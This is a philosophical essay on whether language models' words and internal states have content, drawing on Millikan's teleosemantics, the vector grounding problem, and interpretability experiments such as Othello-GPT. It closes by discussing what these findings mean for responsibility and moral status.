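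Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that meaning plays no part in what a model prints. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on ours and print the same sentences. That seems right, but an externalist would expect it. Dennett's coin detector was physically the same in the United States and in Panama, and its state still meant different things. Likewise, two identical models can differ in content that depends on their history and not only on their insides.

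Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to explain how that history gives a word its function. On this theory, people keep repeating a word because speakers and hearers both benefit from it, as cells keep copying a gene because of what it does. The function of an ordinary statement, for example, is to produce a true belief in the hearer. It keeps that function even if nobody believes it, and no particular thought has to accompany it.

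A chatbot's "bat" belongs to the same line of copies if the word's past usefulness helps to explain why the model printed it. Grindrod argues that it does, because a model learns from an enormous record of how people have used the word and becomes sensitive to the factors that led them to use it. The ants' tracks, by contrast, match the word by coincidence. Grindrod thinks a simple program that prints whichever word most often follows the previous one is too shallow to pick up why people chose the word.

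Grindrod also draws on the philosopher of language Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who deal directly with the bearer of a name from people who only pick up what others say about it. A language model depends on others for everything it talks about, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle, but in Grindrod's view it still uses the names.

This gives good support to the idea that a model's words have their ordinary English meanings without help from readers, even in a reply that nobody opens. It gives no support to the idea that the model has thoughts, and Grindrod doesn't claim that it does, since he doubts that prediction gives a model any mental states with content. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also stress that even if Grindrod is right about Millikan's theory, that is no reason to credit a model with mental properties.

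### Whether training can do what selection does

If natural selection can give a gene content without a mind, perhaps training can do the same for the states inside a model. To see how close the comparison is, we need to know what training consists of. It begins with *pretraining*, which goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads the start of a text, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place", and gives every possible next token a probability.
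2. A program compares this with the token that actually came next, "twice". If the model gave it a probability of 1/4, the penalty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A probability of 1/2 would have cost only one bit.
3. For each of the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms vectors, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty. It then shifts every weight a little in the better direction.
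4. The program repeats this over a vast collection of texts.

Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same question, and the program adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, while keeping the model fairly close to its earlier version.

Training resembles natural selection in one important way, though the two processes also differ. In both, a thing's effects help explain why it is there, which is the core of Millikan's idea of a proper function. The thick-fur variant is common on the plateau because it helped earlier foxes. A pattern is in a model's weights because similar patterns lowered the penalty earlier in training.

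| | Foxes on the plateau | Pretraining | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The genes of different foxes | The weights of one model, over time | The weights of one model, over time |
| What decides which variants last | Whether foxes survive the cold | Whether the model predicts what a person wrote | Which answer a rater prefers |
| How a success carries over | Cubs inherit the gene | The adjusted weights remain in place | The adjusted weights remain in place |
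| Who set the standard | Nobody | Engineers | Engineers and raters |

Content does not seem to require a history of reproduction. A person's idea of uranium has no line of ancestors in which natural selection preserved it, yet few people would deny that it is about uranium. Many theories of content therefore let functions come from learning as well as from evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), for example, argues that learning, design and evolution can all supply functions, provided that the states reliably guide successful behaviour. A stricter follower of Millikan could reply that the human ability to learn itself evolved, whereas engineers chose the procedure by which a model learns. That objection concerns design rather than reproduction.

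The difference between the two kinds of reward matters more. Lightning often strikes the same place twice, but pretraining rewards the model for completing the saying that it never does, because people write it. So a state that helps to predict text succeeds when it matches what people say, whether or not it is true. Grindrod makes the point with an invented language whose words refer to nothing. A model could presumably learn to continue texts in that language very well, but its states would have nothing in the world to be about.

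Coelho Mollo and Millière give the fullest argument that models can nevertheless have states about the world. They call the difficulty the *vector grounding problem*, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Drawing on theories like Millikan's, they hold that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning gave it the function of doing so.

The first condition is easy to meet. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. A model gets all its information second-hand like this, from text whose writers lived in the world. The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of a model's states is to predict the next token, which concerns only text. But a state can have a further function if it helps to predict tokens, or to please raters, *by* tracking something outside the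 text.

Their stronger case concerns training on preferences. Suppose raters rank answers only by accuracy. Training then strengthens the internal states that lead to accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world, not on patterns in language. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg although nearly all fail.

Here, however, a rater's judgement does the selecting. If the raters share a false belief, training strengthens whatever produces the falsehood. On the plateau, by contrast, cold killed the foxes with thin fur whatever anybody thought about the weather. This difference is small when raters are reliable, and smaller still when selection depends directly on results rather than opinions. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training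 combines images, bodily states and actions. Some of the robot's internal states persist because they help it to change its surroundings in the intended way.

Grindrod objects instead that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already wrote impressively before any training on preferences, and that it would be odd if a minor finishing step determined whether a model had content. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, likewise thinks that such training controls a model's output and hardly changes what it represents. But this later training is now harder to call minor, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, it has become more and more central to what models can do. It is also doubtful that a minor change can't make a difference to content. On Shea's account, a fox gene that spread because of the cold could come to represent thorns, without changing itself, if thick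 fur began to protect against thorns.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic worry. Theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents once an organised system already uses that state to guide its behaviour, but not how such a system arose. Training alone therefore can't show that a language model's states have content. We also need evidence that one part of the network uses what another part produces.

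### A game board inside a network

The clearest evidence of this kind comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and turn over any line of the opponent's discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million computer-generated games, giving it only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. Only about one in 10,000 of the moves it predicted was illegal.

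The researchers found that they could read the state of each square from the vectors inside the network. When they changed the vectors so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. In tests on positions that could arise in a real game, its predictions differed from the correct list of moves for that board by about 0.1 moves on average, compared with about 2.7 when the researchers left the vectors alone. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that the network stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the predictions changed accordingly.

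In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave the company's commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a sentence to finish about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Between the prompt and the answer they found internal activity that corresponded to Texas, a word that appears in neither. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The pattern for Georgia produced "Atlanta". They reported that their method gave a satisfying account of the model's workings for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

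These experiments show that the network's later layers work as a reader. They respond systematically to the state of the board, or to the pattern for a U.S. state, even for combinations that the experimenters made up. A ribosome does the same when it translates a gene that no cell has ever contained. The later layers respond this way because doing so lowered the penalty during training.

Replacing a codon changes the amino acid in a predictable way, but that alone doesn't show that codons are about amino acids. The experiments on models leave the same question open. The Othello games came from a program that picked legal moves, so there were no physical discs or board. One could say that the network's states are about squares and discs, about the program's record of each game, or only about the list of moves, which fully determines the position. All three descriptions predict the same result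 when somebody alters the vectors. The Texas pattern might also be about either Texas or the words that tend to appear near "Texas" in English. It is similarly hard to choose between "fly", "food" and "protein" as what the frog's visual signal is about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a network trained on Othello games to argue, tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes give a model's internal states a function that concerns more than text. Many different orders of play lead to the same position, so keeping track of the board takes far less storage than memorising games. They think this works only in limited areas, because most writing doesn't follow rules as strict as those of a board game. They also suggest that what a model represents may not match human concepts. A mild example is that the Othello network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

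### Whether a designer makes the content borrowed

Critics can accept all this and still say that the content belongs to people. In a comment on the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning enters a model from outside, through the people who write the texts, set the targets and interpret the results. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, compares a model to an automatic controller, such as a car's cruise control. He says that engineers also tune a controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a person judges the success.

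To find out whether a particular content is derived, we have to ask whether anybody had it in mind beforehand, not just whether somebody designed the thing that carries it. The engineers who made the rebuilt bacterium Ochre had decided which amino acid UGA should add before any cell used that assignment. But the Venter team's synthetic chromosome contains both text whose meaning comes from its designers and genes, such as *dnaA*, whose functions come from natural selection.

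The controller in a car fails this test, because an engineer knows in advance which voltage stands for which speed. Nobody decided which pattern in a network should stand for an opponent's disc or for Texas, and researchers had to search for the patterns after training. The engineers did choose the standard of success, but choosing a standard doesn't supply the content. Suppose the farmer's only standard is health, and she breeds from whichever cubs survive the winter. Thick fur may become common in her pens because of the cold, although she never thought about fur or cold. If the variant then represents a cold climate, it doesn't get this content from her.

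Many of the people who wrote the training texts, however, did have Texas in mind. On Haugeland's photocopy test, a model's state about Texas would be derived from them because they already had thoughts with the same content. But the same is true of a person who knows Texas only from books. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's states depend on these writers, but still call the states "intrinsically" meaningful. They mean only that the states would keep their content if nobody were interpreting them, not that the states have it by their own nature. In that sense, a model's states could depend on human writers for their content and not on users at all.

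The Othello network depends less on people. People invented the game and wrote the program that generated the moves, but no author was thinking about the positions that came up in those 20 million games. If the network's states represent the board, nobody gave them their particular content, such as that the disc on a certain square is the opponent's. Dennett's hibernation robot is similar, since it would also form plans about dangers that its owner never foresaw.

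### What follows for minds and moral status

None of this shows that a model understands anything or has experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state can have content without the system having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it lets us distinguish a state that is false from one that merely leads to something unwelcome, and helps researchers predict the effects of altering that state. Nobody thinks that a fox's genes understand the weather, but biologists have the same reasons to take an interest in the content of genes.

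Others think the question matters more. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent who makes commitments and treats actions as its own, which in turn requires meaning that exists for the agent itself. He concludes that language models are not responsible for what they do, however sensible their moral reasoning sounds, and that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them remain responsible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a chatbot asserts nothing, its answers are not testimony, and we need another explanation of how people learn from them.

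Keshet's conclusion could be true even if a model's states have content. If Shea is right, the thick-fur variant has content, but it would be absurd to blame it for making foxes in the valley uncomfortable. Keshet's conditions for responsibility are much closer to what a person has than to what selection gives a gene.

Moral status is a further question, about whether a being's interests count for their own sake, so that one could wrong it. Many people think this depends on whether it can feel. Freire and colleagues warn that crediting a system with competence, or even agency, does not automatically imply that it has experiences or welfare. They think fluent language makes this mistake especially tempting, and they compare it with seeing faces in clouds. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, connects mind and meaning more tightly. On this view, organisms achieve grounding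 through a concerned encounter with the world, and even very simple minds can do so without representing it. Adding the right internal states to a language model would therefore not produce grounding.

Neither Cojocariu's position nor that of Coelho Mollo and Millière gives reason to expect that evidence about a model's vectors will settle whether the model has a point of view. A system that feels nothing can have a state that is about Texas, and the reverse combination is conceivable too. Lerchner holds that symbols need a conscious mapmaker but allows that a machine could be conscious because of what it is physically made of. Such a machine could still print sentences whose meaning came entirely from us.
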